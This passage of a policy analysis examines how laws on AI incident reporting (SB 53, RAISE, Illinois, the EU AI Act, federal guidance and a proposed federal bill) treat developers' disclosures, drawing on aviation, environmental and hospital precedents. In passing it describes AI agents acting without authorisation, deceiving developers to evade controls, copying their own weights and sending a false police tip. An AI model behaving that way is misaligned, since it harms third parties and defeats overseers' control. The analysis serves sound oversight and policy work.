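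Stafford also points out that a discount for reporters cannot by itself persuade more companies to obey the rule in the first place, since it only makes violations cheaper. It can still reduce harm if companies must repair what they report, because some will repair problems the regulator would never have found.

### Reports from pilots and air traffic controllers

Denmark weakened its protection for aviation reports in 1997, when its freedom of information law required the aviation regulator to reveal their contents. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by the regulator's director of quality and analysis. Denmark later strengthened the protection.

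In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new system under which officials may not disclose a report and prosecutors may not use it against the person who filed it. The protection applies only to reports filed within 72 hours and does not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol.

Danish air traffic controllers reported roughly three times as many losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, in the year after the change as in the year before it. These reports rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, according to GAIN, an international network for sharing aviation safety information. Total reports rose from 15 to 980, but that comparison exaggerates the effect because the other 930 or so reports covered events that controllers had not been reporting at all.

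Some of that new information was useful. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, describes many reports of situations in which an aircraft could have strayed onto a runway. Pilots, who had already been filing reports, filed over 75% more. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in early 2007, so the increase had lasted.

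It is harder to say how much of the increase came from the protection. The same law made it an offence not to report, which gave controllers another reason to do so. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also set up a new investigation department, briefed its controllers at length, let them report by computer and told them what came of each report. Nobody compared Denmark with a similar country that had changed only one of these things.

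Dekker and Laursen wrote that systems that had shifted to confidentiality "all show a huge increase" in reports. Their claim depends partly on the Danish case, because one of the two accounts they cite as examples is by Peter Majgard Nørbjerg of Naviair, who reported the Danish controllers' figures.

The falls in reporting are better evidence that exposure matters, because fewer things seem to have changed at once. Reporting fell in the Netherlands as well as in Denmark after 1997. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the journalist Julian Moxon that reports then fell by half. The Danish and Dutch figures both come from officials who wanted stronger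 protection, but the drops are large. EIA saw no such fall after withdrawing its promise in 1991, but most of its surveys were compulsory, whereas Danish pilots in 1997 could stop reporting.

Accidents are so rare in a country as small as Denmark that a few years' totals reveal almost nothing about whether aviation became safer, so Christensen used a type of near miss, runway incursions by private pilots, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. These rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003 and then fell to 31, 18 and 9. The regulator had run a campaign against them in autumn 2002, and its analysis traced the problem mainly to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights.

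The rise in 2003 may mean only that the campaign had taught pilots what to report. The later fall is more encouraging because total reports stayed about level, which makes it less likely that pilots had gone back to hiding their mistakes. But the airport may also have had fewer training flights, and Christensen does not give the number of flights.

Safety can also improve without more reports. Some years after two fatal accidents in 2001 and 2002, Eurocontrol published an independent study that found European air traffic management had become safer in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing, according to FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on the lack of legal protection in most European countries.

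NASA's system for pilots is older than any of these, but officials have evaluated it surprisingly little. It received about 400 reports a month in its early years and several thousand a month by the 2010s. Over the same period, air traffic grew, online forms replaced much of the paper, and airlines began forwarding reports that their employees had filed under ASAP. Some of the growth may also have come from more pilots wanting the sanction waiver. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), a study of environmental disclosures, cites congressional auditors who found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring the effectiveness of the system, which was then almost 30 years old.

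A count of reports is much more informative if researchers know how many events took place. They rarely do, but collisions between aircraft and wildlife are an exception. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions involving commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Pilots face no punishment for hitting wildlife, so the model predicts a high reporting rate. The estimate does not measure how often pilots report their own mistakes.

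### What companies disclosed to the environmental regulator

The best evidence on companies, rather than individuals, comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces federal pollution law. Its Audit Policy has offered a partial sanction waiver since 1995. An EPA fine has two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity" component, punishes it. The EPA waives the entire gravity component if the company finds the violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. It waives 75% of that component if the company found the violation another way but meets the other conditions. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify.

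The EPA regarded the policy as a success because by October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that the EPA had brought through ordinary enforcement.

Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but 17% of those in ordinary enforcement. Before any discount, the average fine per violation was $5,674 for companies that disclosed violations and $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases. In one disclosure, the telephone company GTE reported 511 failures to notify authorities of batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

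The disclosures had some value because they revealed a problem that inspectors seldom caught. Well over half the disclosed violations were of a single rule, which requires companies to tell local authorities about hazardous substances on their sites so that the authorities can prepare for an emergency. That rule hardly appeared in the EPA's ordinary cases. Those cases are also an imperfect basis for comparison, because they show where inspectors looked and not everything that companies did wrong. But pollution itself was largely missing from the disclosures, and reducing it is the EPA's main job.

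The terms of the discount may explain this. A company that reports still has to pay back whatever it saved, so it gains by reporting only if the punitive share of the fine is larger than its chance of escaping detection. With a 20% chance of detection, the punitive share must be over 80%. GTE saved only about $52,000 by not filing its notices, and the punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so it would have gained by reporting even if it had put the chance of detection at 3%. A factory that has put off buying expensive pollution controls may have saved much more, and if its savings make up half the fine, it gains by reporting only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

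Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation properly because they knew how the fine was divided in only a few cases. They also suggested that missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than leaks. A company that admits to illegal emissions is also more likely to be sued by private citizens than one that admits to filing a form late. Some companies may even have disclosed trivial violations to draw attention away from serious ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed testing this last possibility by having the EPA announce in selected areas that disclosure would not affect a company's chance of inspection, then checking whether the disclosures changed.

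They also questioned whether companies should have to disclose at all. A company that audits itself, finds a leak and repairs it without telling anyone has done most of what the EPA wants. They thought the EPA could reduce the fine whenever a company's own audit had helped inspectors detect a violation. Companies would then have less reason to avoid audits. But the EPA, and other companies with the same equipment, would hear about fewer problems.

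### Whether companies that disclose behave better

In a 2007 study of facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, Toffel and Short found that those that had disclosed violations under the Audit Policy had better compliance records afterwards. Regulators also inspected these facilities less often, especially if their records were already good. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was real, because inspectors who visit less often will usually find fewer violations.

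A 2008 version by Toffel and Short, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, counted abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure that depends less on inspectors. These events became less frequent at facilities that had committed to policing themselves, but the researchers found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean records and none at those with a history of problems. The published article, Toffel and Short (2011), concluded that regulators treated disclosure as a sign of effective self-policing and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. That is sensible for companies with good records, but a company with a poor record could disclose something trivial and receive fewer inspections without becoming safer, which is the strategy that Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected.

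None of this proves that the policy caused the improvement. Companies choose whether to disclose, and one that has just hired a competent environmental manager may both disclose old violations and commit fewer new ones. The EPA's own evidence was weaker still. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, the agency's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey in 1999 of a small number of companies that had used the policy.

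Researchers disagree about the model's prediction that inspections drive disclosure. Toffel and Short found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that did not, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased its use. The comparison may have hidden an effect, because the authorities had caught every company in the second group breaking the law, and those companies had probably received more attention from inspectors than most.

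Many states went further than the EPA. During the 1990s several companies, most famously Coors in Colorado, discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions, reported them to regulators and received substantial fines. States responded with laws that protected environmental audits. By August 2001, according to an EPA list, 25 states had made audit documents privileged, and 20 of them also offered what they called immunity, a waiver of penalties for companies that reported and corrected violations.

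The EPA opposed these laws and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that passed them. Two of its officials, Stoner and Miller (1999), reported that a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures had found no effect on whether companies audited themselves or disclosed violations. Stoner and Miller were hardly neutral, but the EPA did not conduct the survey. Toffel and Short found some evidence that state immunity encouraged companies to disclose to the EPA, but none that privilege did.

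The effect on pollution was different. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and compared pollution under different laws, allowing for lasting differences between industries and for national trends. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections, while sweeping immunity increased both. The results fit Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, since a modest cut in penalties can make an audit worthwhile, but a company that expects no penalty has little reason to pay for safeguards.

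If privilege reduced pollution without increasing disclosure, companies may have used it to find and repair problems without reporting them. But the survey found that the laws did not increase auditing, which counts against that explanation. Guerrero and Innes also studied states that had chosen their own laws, and a legislature that grants sweeping immunity may be lenient with polluters in other ways. The researchers adjusted for state politics, but such adjustments are never complete.

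### Hospitals and apologies

A strong privilege can lead many hospitals to join a reporting scheme. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found in *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) that 59% of general hospitals worked with an organisation that receives privileged safety reports. Nearly all of these hospitals found it valuable, and four in five thought its feedback had helped prevent later events.

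These are the opinions of hospitals that had chosen to join, and the inspector general did not measure whether their patients suffered fewer injuries. Larger hospitals also had a reason to join besides the privilege, because federal health insurance rules had begun to push them towards these organisations or similar programmes. Hospitals also named doubts about the legal protection as a difficulty, which is unsurprising given the court rulings in Kentucky and Florida. Sharing lessons between hospitals took much longer than signing them up. The national network of databases that Congress had planned for pooling the reports opened only in 2019, 14 years after the Act.

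Most states have also passed apology laws, which prevent a patient from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence in a malpractice trial. Some cover admissions of fault too. Legislators hoped that doctors would speak more openly and that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), by Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, compared doctors in states with and without apology laws, using eight years of claims from an insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws made a lawsuit more likely and increased the average payment. For surgeons, the laws made no substantial difference.

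The likely reason is that a patient often knows when an operation has gone wrong, but may learn of a missed diagnosis only from the apology. The law keeps the doctor's words from the jury, but the patient now knows there was an error and can prove it from her chart. The researchers did not measure whether doctors apologised more often or care improved, so the laws may still have done some good. But a doctor who relied on the protection could end up worse off than one who had said nothing. A company that reports a hazard under a privilege runs a similar risk if the government then issues a warning, because injured customers will learn of the hazard and can look for it in the company's other records.

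## What AI laws now do with a developer's report

California already requires companies that build frontier AI models to report their most serious incidents. New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own reporting duty. These laws keep the reports at least partly hidden from the public and from competitors, but their reporting rules do not stop the officials who receive a report from using it to fine the developer. Developers also have no equivalent of the EPA's published discount for companies that disclose violations, which lets a factory manager estimate what a disclosure will cost.

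### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. It covers companies that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and face stricter rules, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff.

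A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can qualify even if nobody is hurt.

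The report can be brief. The section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The reasons carry the most risk for the developer. If a model escaped control and someone was hurt, the developer has to write that it lost control of the model and that the loss of control caused the injury. A plaintiff would otherwise need expert witnesses to prove both. The plaintiff can ask for the report in discovery, because the section exempts it only from the California Public Records Act.

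The Office of Emergency Services does not fine anyone, but it may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", as may the attorney general. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they need not consider whether the recipient will penalise the developer.

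Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to report and failing to follow the safety framework that the developer must publish, so a report filed on time can still become evidence for a fine. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a person will review every alert from its monitoring system within an hour. It then reports an incident on time and discloses that a model had been copying files for two days before anyone read the alerts. The report would show that the developer had not followed its framework. A use bar like CIRCIA's would stop the attorney general from relying on the report, but SB 53's reporting section has none.

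The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote applies only to large developers, although every frontier developer has to report incidents. A smaller company that concealed an incident would not face this fine but could still be sued.

The public-records exemption also leaves out the most urgent notices. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The exemption covers reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so a notice to the police would need other protection, such as California gives to many investigative files. If the state sends a copy to a federal agency, FOIA governs requests for it, and FOIA's exemption for records shielded by another law does not apply when that law is a California statute. The developer would have to argue that an account of its model's misbehaviour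 is confidential commercial information.

Reports of minor incidents may have no protection. The false homicide tip and the visa applications did not kill or injure anyone, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report them under SB 53. If it had reported them to the Office of Emergency Services anyway, the exemption might not have applied, because it covers reports of critical safety incidents.

### New York and Illinois

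New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) with definitions and penalties that differed from California's. An amendment that became law in March 2026 closely aligned the two laws, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both have shorter deadlines than California's and higher fines for repeat violations.

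| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
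| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use bar in the reporting rules | None | None | None |

The New York office that receives the reports is part of the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers, according to KPMG. The office may pass reports to other government bodies. It must also consider, for each report, whether to send it to the state attorney general, who enforces the Act, according to a clause-by-clause restatement of the law by the insurance publisher IRMI. California, by contrast, leaves open whether a report will reach the enforcer.

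RAISE does not allow private lawsuits over violations of the Act itself. But its duties add to those under other laws, and it does not limit existing rights and remedies, so a person injured by a model can still sue for negligence. The developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report directly to the emergency management agency and the attorney general at the same time. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Pilots, by contrast, can report to NASA, which has no power over licences. Southwest Airlines also reported to its own regulator, the FAA, but the FAA had promised to waive the penalty if the airline met its conditions. The Illinois reporting section contains no such promise.

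From 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor must describe any material departure from the Act's rules on safety frameworks. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report and sends one to the attorney general. If Illinois later added a use bar that covered only incident reports, the attorney general could often still learn of the same failure from the audit report. Illinois exempts incident reports, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests.

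The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that has three days to explain an incident will get some facts wrong, and it may file an amended report when it learns more. The exception protects a developer that makes an honest mistake about what happened, but not one that accurately reports something it should have prevented.

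The shorter deadline would have mattered in the Philadelphia case if the tip had been a critical safety incident. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, which is within California's limit but well past 72 hours. The 72 days before Anthropic found it would not have counted under any of the three laws, because the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to believe that one has occurred. A company with poor monitoring therefore has longer to report, unless its framework promised better monitoring.

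### When silence costs less

The fines for failing to report are small compared with what reporting can cost. Suppose a large developer in California expects that reporting an incident will lead to lawsuits and investigations costing $10 million. If it conceals the incident, it has a 20% chance of being exposed and paying the same $10 million plus the $1 million fine. The expected cost of concealment is 20% of $11 million, or $2.2 million. The fine would have to be $40 million to make concealment as expensive as reporting.

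With a $1 million fine, reporting saves the developer money only if the developer thinks the chance of exposure is above about 91%. This calculation leaves out reputational damage and the anger of a jury that learns of a cover-up, both of which could be large. It also leaves out companies that would report because they think they should.

Employees can raise that chance more than inspectors can. If a dozen engineers have investigated an incident, their employer can hardly assume that none of them will report it. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Kodama and Chen add that a broader California law protects every employee in the state who reports a violation, which would include a missed incident report. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois has amended its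 whistleblower law to protect people who disclose breaches of the new Act.

Supporters of these laws want different things from the reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy while letting government bodies check companies' claims. A purpose limit like the one on statistical surveys would suit the first aim, since a legislature that wants evidence about a whole industry has little need to fine the company that supplied it. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), AEI's comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey values mandated transparency because it holds developers to their safety commitments. For that purpose, a state has to be able to act on what it learns. The three legislatures use one report for both aims, a combination that Wei and Heim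 found few safety-critical industries attempting.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, sets out how to comply. According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

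These categories reach further than the American ones, since a serious breach counts even if nobody was injured. The reports must also contain much more, including an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events, and the corrective measures taken or recommended. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A frontier developer therefore has to send the regulator the same kind of root cause analysis that a Kentucky hospital can keep out of court after a patient falls, as the state's supreme court confirmed in 2025.

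Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. One stated purpose of that confidentiality is to protect the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and the article leaves in place duties to give information under national criminal law. It bars officials from showing a report to a competitor but does not prevent them from opening a case. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

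The Code's safety chapter addresses the subject in one sentence of a recital, where the signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is a weak assurance because the companies make it and the Commission promises nothing. The same statement from the Commission would not help much either, because a regulator does not need an admission when the report already gives the date on which the company disabled a safeguard.

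The recital would not help in an American court either, where a plaintiff can use a company's own statement against it even if the statement did not concede fault. Article 78 binds the European authorities but does not cover the copy in the developer's files in San Francisco, so a Californian plaintiff could ask for that copy in discovery. The FTC obtained the St. Regis Paper Company's copies of its census reports in much the same way.

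Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, report an incident to the authority that supervises such products in the country where it occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. When a national authority sets a fine under the Act, it must consider whether the company reported the infringement itself. Self-reporting may therefore lower a company's fine, but the company cannot calculate the reduction beforehand.

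The EU has a stronger rule for aviation. Its 2014 regulation forbids governments from starting proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they learned of only through a mandatory report. The AI Act, which the EU passed ten years later, has no equivalent.

### The federal channel

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report safety incidents. A bipartisan bill was still a discussion draft in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Federal agencies have instead asked for voluntary reports.

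On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA handles signals intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, and "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

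These definitions do not require an injury, so they cover events that the state laws miss. The agencies' examples include an unauthorised financial transaction and an agent that contacts outsiders without authorisation, which describes the false tip to the Philadelphia police fairly well. The definition excludes an agent that misbehaved because an attacker fed it malicious instructions.

The agencies recommend that a developer first make any report the law requires, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Other developers most need this information because an agent that ignored its limits in one laboratory may do the same in another.

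The guidance does not protect a developer that submits a report. The three agencies cannot create a privilege or bind a state attorney general by publishing voluntary advice, and the National Law Review notes that the document does not mention privilege. Any protection comes from the older cyber laws and depends on what happened and where the developer sends its report.

If an agent breaks into another company's server during a test and the developer voluntarily reports this to CISA, CIRCIA appears to bar regulators from using the report to penalise the developer. The bar covers information they obtained "solely through reporting directly to" CISA. If the developer then follows the guidance and sends a fuller account to NIST, a regulator that gets a copy from NIST can argue that it has another source. The 2015 information-sharing law may cover the technical details of the break-in. But its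 protection from lawsuits over sharing generally requires the company to use the Homeland Security channel, and neither NIST nor the NSA is part of that department.

If the agent had filled in a public form instead, probably neither cyber law would apply. The three agencies point out that a control incident need not be a cybersecurity incident, because a control incident comes from an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system.

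NIST at least has no power to fine a developer, so it could collect reports as NASA does in aviation. But NASA removes the pilot's name, and the FAA's own regulation bars it from using NASA's reports in enforcement. No comparable rule stops the FTC from asking NIST for a developer's report. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that federal agencies may share information unless a statute clearly forbids it, so NIST would need such a statute to refuse. NIST has not finished designing the system. It plans to examine what AI incident reporting requires, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, after a workshop with more than 400 participants.

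The states have left room for a federal system. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then choose to comply with that instead. A developer that falls short of the federal standard it chose violates California law, so even voluntary guidance would become binding on it. The federal rule need not require a report to California, so if Congress created a channel with a use bar, a developer could satisfy SB 53 without giving the state an unprotected copy. That would not work in New York, where a developer that relies on a federal standard must send its reports to the state office at the same time. A federal use bar would help there only if it also bound the states, as CIRCIA's does.

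### Disclosures in the hands of officials and plaintiffs

The October guidance may also help people who sue. The National Law Review predicts that the practices it recommends will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which is the central question in a negligence case. One recommended practice is to shut down a misbehaving agent automatically and pause similar ones. If a developer reports that it stopped one agent and left 40 copies running, a plaintiff can compare that account with the government's advice.

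The agencies also recommend preserving model checkpoints, reasoning traces and the tool calls the system rejected, to the extent an investigation needs them. Engineers cannot explain an incident without these records, and plaintiffs will want them too. The National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which may protect the analysis but won't protect the logs.

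SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework of safety commitments, which others can compare with their reports. The FTC could treat a published framework as deceptive if an incident report showed that the company was not following it. Investors in a public company could make a similar claim under securities law if the framework had misled them about a risk that mattered to the share price. Both would have to prove more than the incident itself, since a company can follow a sound framework and still have an accident.

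Developers have published a good deal that officials could use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by AI agents between July and October 2026, and about half of these reached an outside party, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article, written by a security company executive, puts the true number above 80, based on his own count of laboratory reports and other documented cases. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of the country's Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

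California's investigation of OpenAI followed the company's public account of the Hugging Face breach. SB 53's exemption did not help OpenAI, because it only exempts a filed report from public disclosure.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a confidential filing has led to a penalty. The exemption that keeps the report from journalists also keeps it from other developers, who would like to know how the state treated the company that filed it. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual summary using only anonymised and aggregated information. The office need not include how many of the companies that reported an incident were later contacted by the attorney general.

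## Proposals to protect AI developers' disclosures

In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the riskiest models to report dangerous events and capabilities to the secretary of commerce. It would also bar governments from using the reports to penalise the developers, a protection that the state AI laws leave out. Most other proposals protect less of the report or rely on officials to show restraint, and a few would shield developers from liability for the harm itself.

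### A use bar for AI incident reports

The secretary would decide which developers the law covers. Those developers would have seven days to report a model that tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, a theft of model weights, or a capability that could help someone mount a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They would also have to report a near miss if luck rather than their safeguards had prevented a serious danger. Each report would give the date of discovery and any known safeguard failure, the facts an opponent would most want.

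One clause provides that a developer's report, and any material created for the sole purpose of preparing it, "may not be received in evidence, subjected to discovery, or otherwise used" in a civil, criminal or administrative case against that developer. Another bars federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against," the developer.

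The second clause is broader than the use bars in the cyber laws. The bill preserves liability only where someone can establish it from "information obtained independently of the report." The bar in the 2015 information-sharing act is limited to "lawful" activities, and the one in CIRCIA is limited to information obtained "solely" through the report.

Suppose a developer reports that an agent copied its own weights to an outside server while an alarm was switched off. The FTC reads the report and demands the alarm's logs. Under CIRCIA, the FTC could say that it got the logs through its own demand. Under Moran's bill, the developer could answer that the FTC would not have known to ask for them, so the logs are not independent of the report. That argument resembles the *Kastigar* rule for compelled testimony. But the bill does not expressly forbid derivative use, and it does not specify who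 must prove where the evidence came from. The developer would probably have to prove it, using files that the FTC holds.

The secretary could pass reports to intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but the restrictions would bind those agencies too. Moran's press release, reproduced in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, mentions the sharing with law enforcement but omits the restrictions. A developer's lawyer who read only the release would think the bill much riskier for developers than it is.

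The bill also cites the paragraph of FOIA that a new exemption has to cite, blocks requests under state public-records laws, and provides that filing a report does not waive any privilege.

The most important gap in Moran's bill is that its evidence clause covers only cases "against the covered model developer that submitted the report". If a hospital used the developer's model to calculate doses and a patient was harmed, she could sue the hospital and subpoena the developer's report for that case. A prosecutor could probably use the report against an engineer who switched off an alarm, since the engineer did not submit it. CIRCIA's evidence clause has no such limit. European aviation law does nearly the opposite of Moran's bill, clearly protecting mechanics but perhaps not airlines. Engineers will supply most of the information in AI incident reports, and under Moran's bill they would have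 a reason to leave out their own mistakes.

Federal agencies could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. Some such exception is necessary because an agency that learns of a dangerous model has to be able to act. But the wording is loose enough that an agency might argue that a fine prevents risk by deterring the next incident. A judge would probably reject that argument because it would leave so little of the bar on using reports. The exception covers only federal agencies, so Florida's attorney general, who asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work, could not have relied on a report filed under the bill.

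The protection also covers only information that a developer submits under the bill's reporting rules, and the bill creates no channel for voluntary reports. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia would probably not have qualified, since Claude was not trying to escape control. A developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies would therefore not know whether its report is protected. CIRCIA avoids much of this problem because its safeguards also cover voluntary reports.

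The information could also get out through Congress. The secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about an urgent report within 48 hours. The use restrictions still apply when one agency passes a report to another, but Congress is not an agency, and a committee chair could describe the incident at a hearing.

The secretary could still use a late report to enforce the reporting duty against the developer. The maximum penalty under Moran's bill is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so the total could reach $40 million in 20 days. In the earlier example, a fine of that size made silence as costly as reporting. Reporting should also cost less than it did in that example, because plaintiffs could not use the report against the developer.

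### What researchers and developers have asked for

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues had called for legal protection two years earlier, in much less detail. Their *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggested safe harbours to "protect companies from legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". This could mean just that nobody may sue a company for filing a report, which is all the EU's NIS2 directive provides, or it could also mean that nobody may use the report's contents against the company. They wanted legislators to borrow from environmental and financial regulation, but environmental law offers two models, the EPA's reduced fines and the states' audit privileges, which protect a company from different opponents.

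Kolt and his colleagues also warned that a duty to disclose safety tests might discourage companies from testing rigorously. Three of the ten worked at Google DeepMind or had done the research there, so they knew the industry's worries firsthand and had some reason to share them.

Kolt and colleagues also proposed limiting who sees a report. Developers would give details of how they train models only to governments, and information about some dangerous capabilities only to certain agencies. Other developers would receive reports of risks and incidents, anonymised if necessary. Kolt and colleagues conceded that readers might still recognise the company from the tests it had run. They thought that a government body with good security should get the company's name. This would help the government follow up, but it would leave the company exposed if nothing restricted what the government did next.

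To encourage companies to take part, they also proposed that only developers that contributed information would receive it from others. Companies might also pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A company that had deposited $50 million and stopped reporting after a year would lose whatever had not yet been returned. The deposit would discourage companies from joining for the publicity and then not reporting, but it could also discourage them from joining at all.

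A safe harbour against lawsuits would not remove some obstacles. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, a tester may have to obtain an answer that is legally secret, and receiving it without authority may be a crime. A chemist who checks a model's recipe for an illegal drug by making the drug would also break the law. Barring the use of disclosures in enforcement would not help much, because the tester needs permission before running the test. Developers also worry that a government office with poor security will leak their reports, which a rule about evidence cannot prevent.

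It is uncertain how much protection alone would achieve. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's reporting system and, like the FAA, had NASA run it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Aviation had advantages that AI lacks. The FAA involved the industry early in designing its system, and strong unions helped run some of its later programmes. AI companies have almost no unions and compete intensely with each other.

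In a survey of health workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery in lawsuits. People's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence, but firms that expect to be sued may also deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves even their own engineers with less to learn from.

Some evidence weighs against barring the use of disclosures in enforcement. Wei and Heim cite a study that found about 10% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft where states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because companies took more care. This benefit arose even though the attorney general enforces the law, and a legislature that adopted a use bar might lose some of it.

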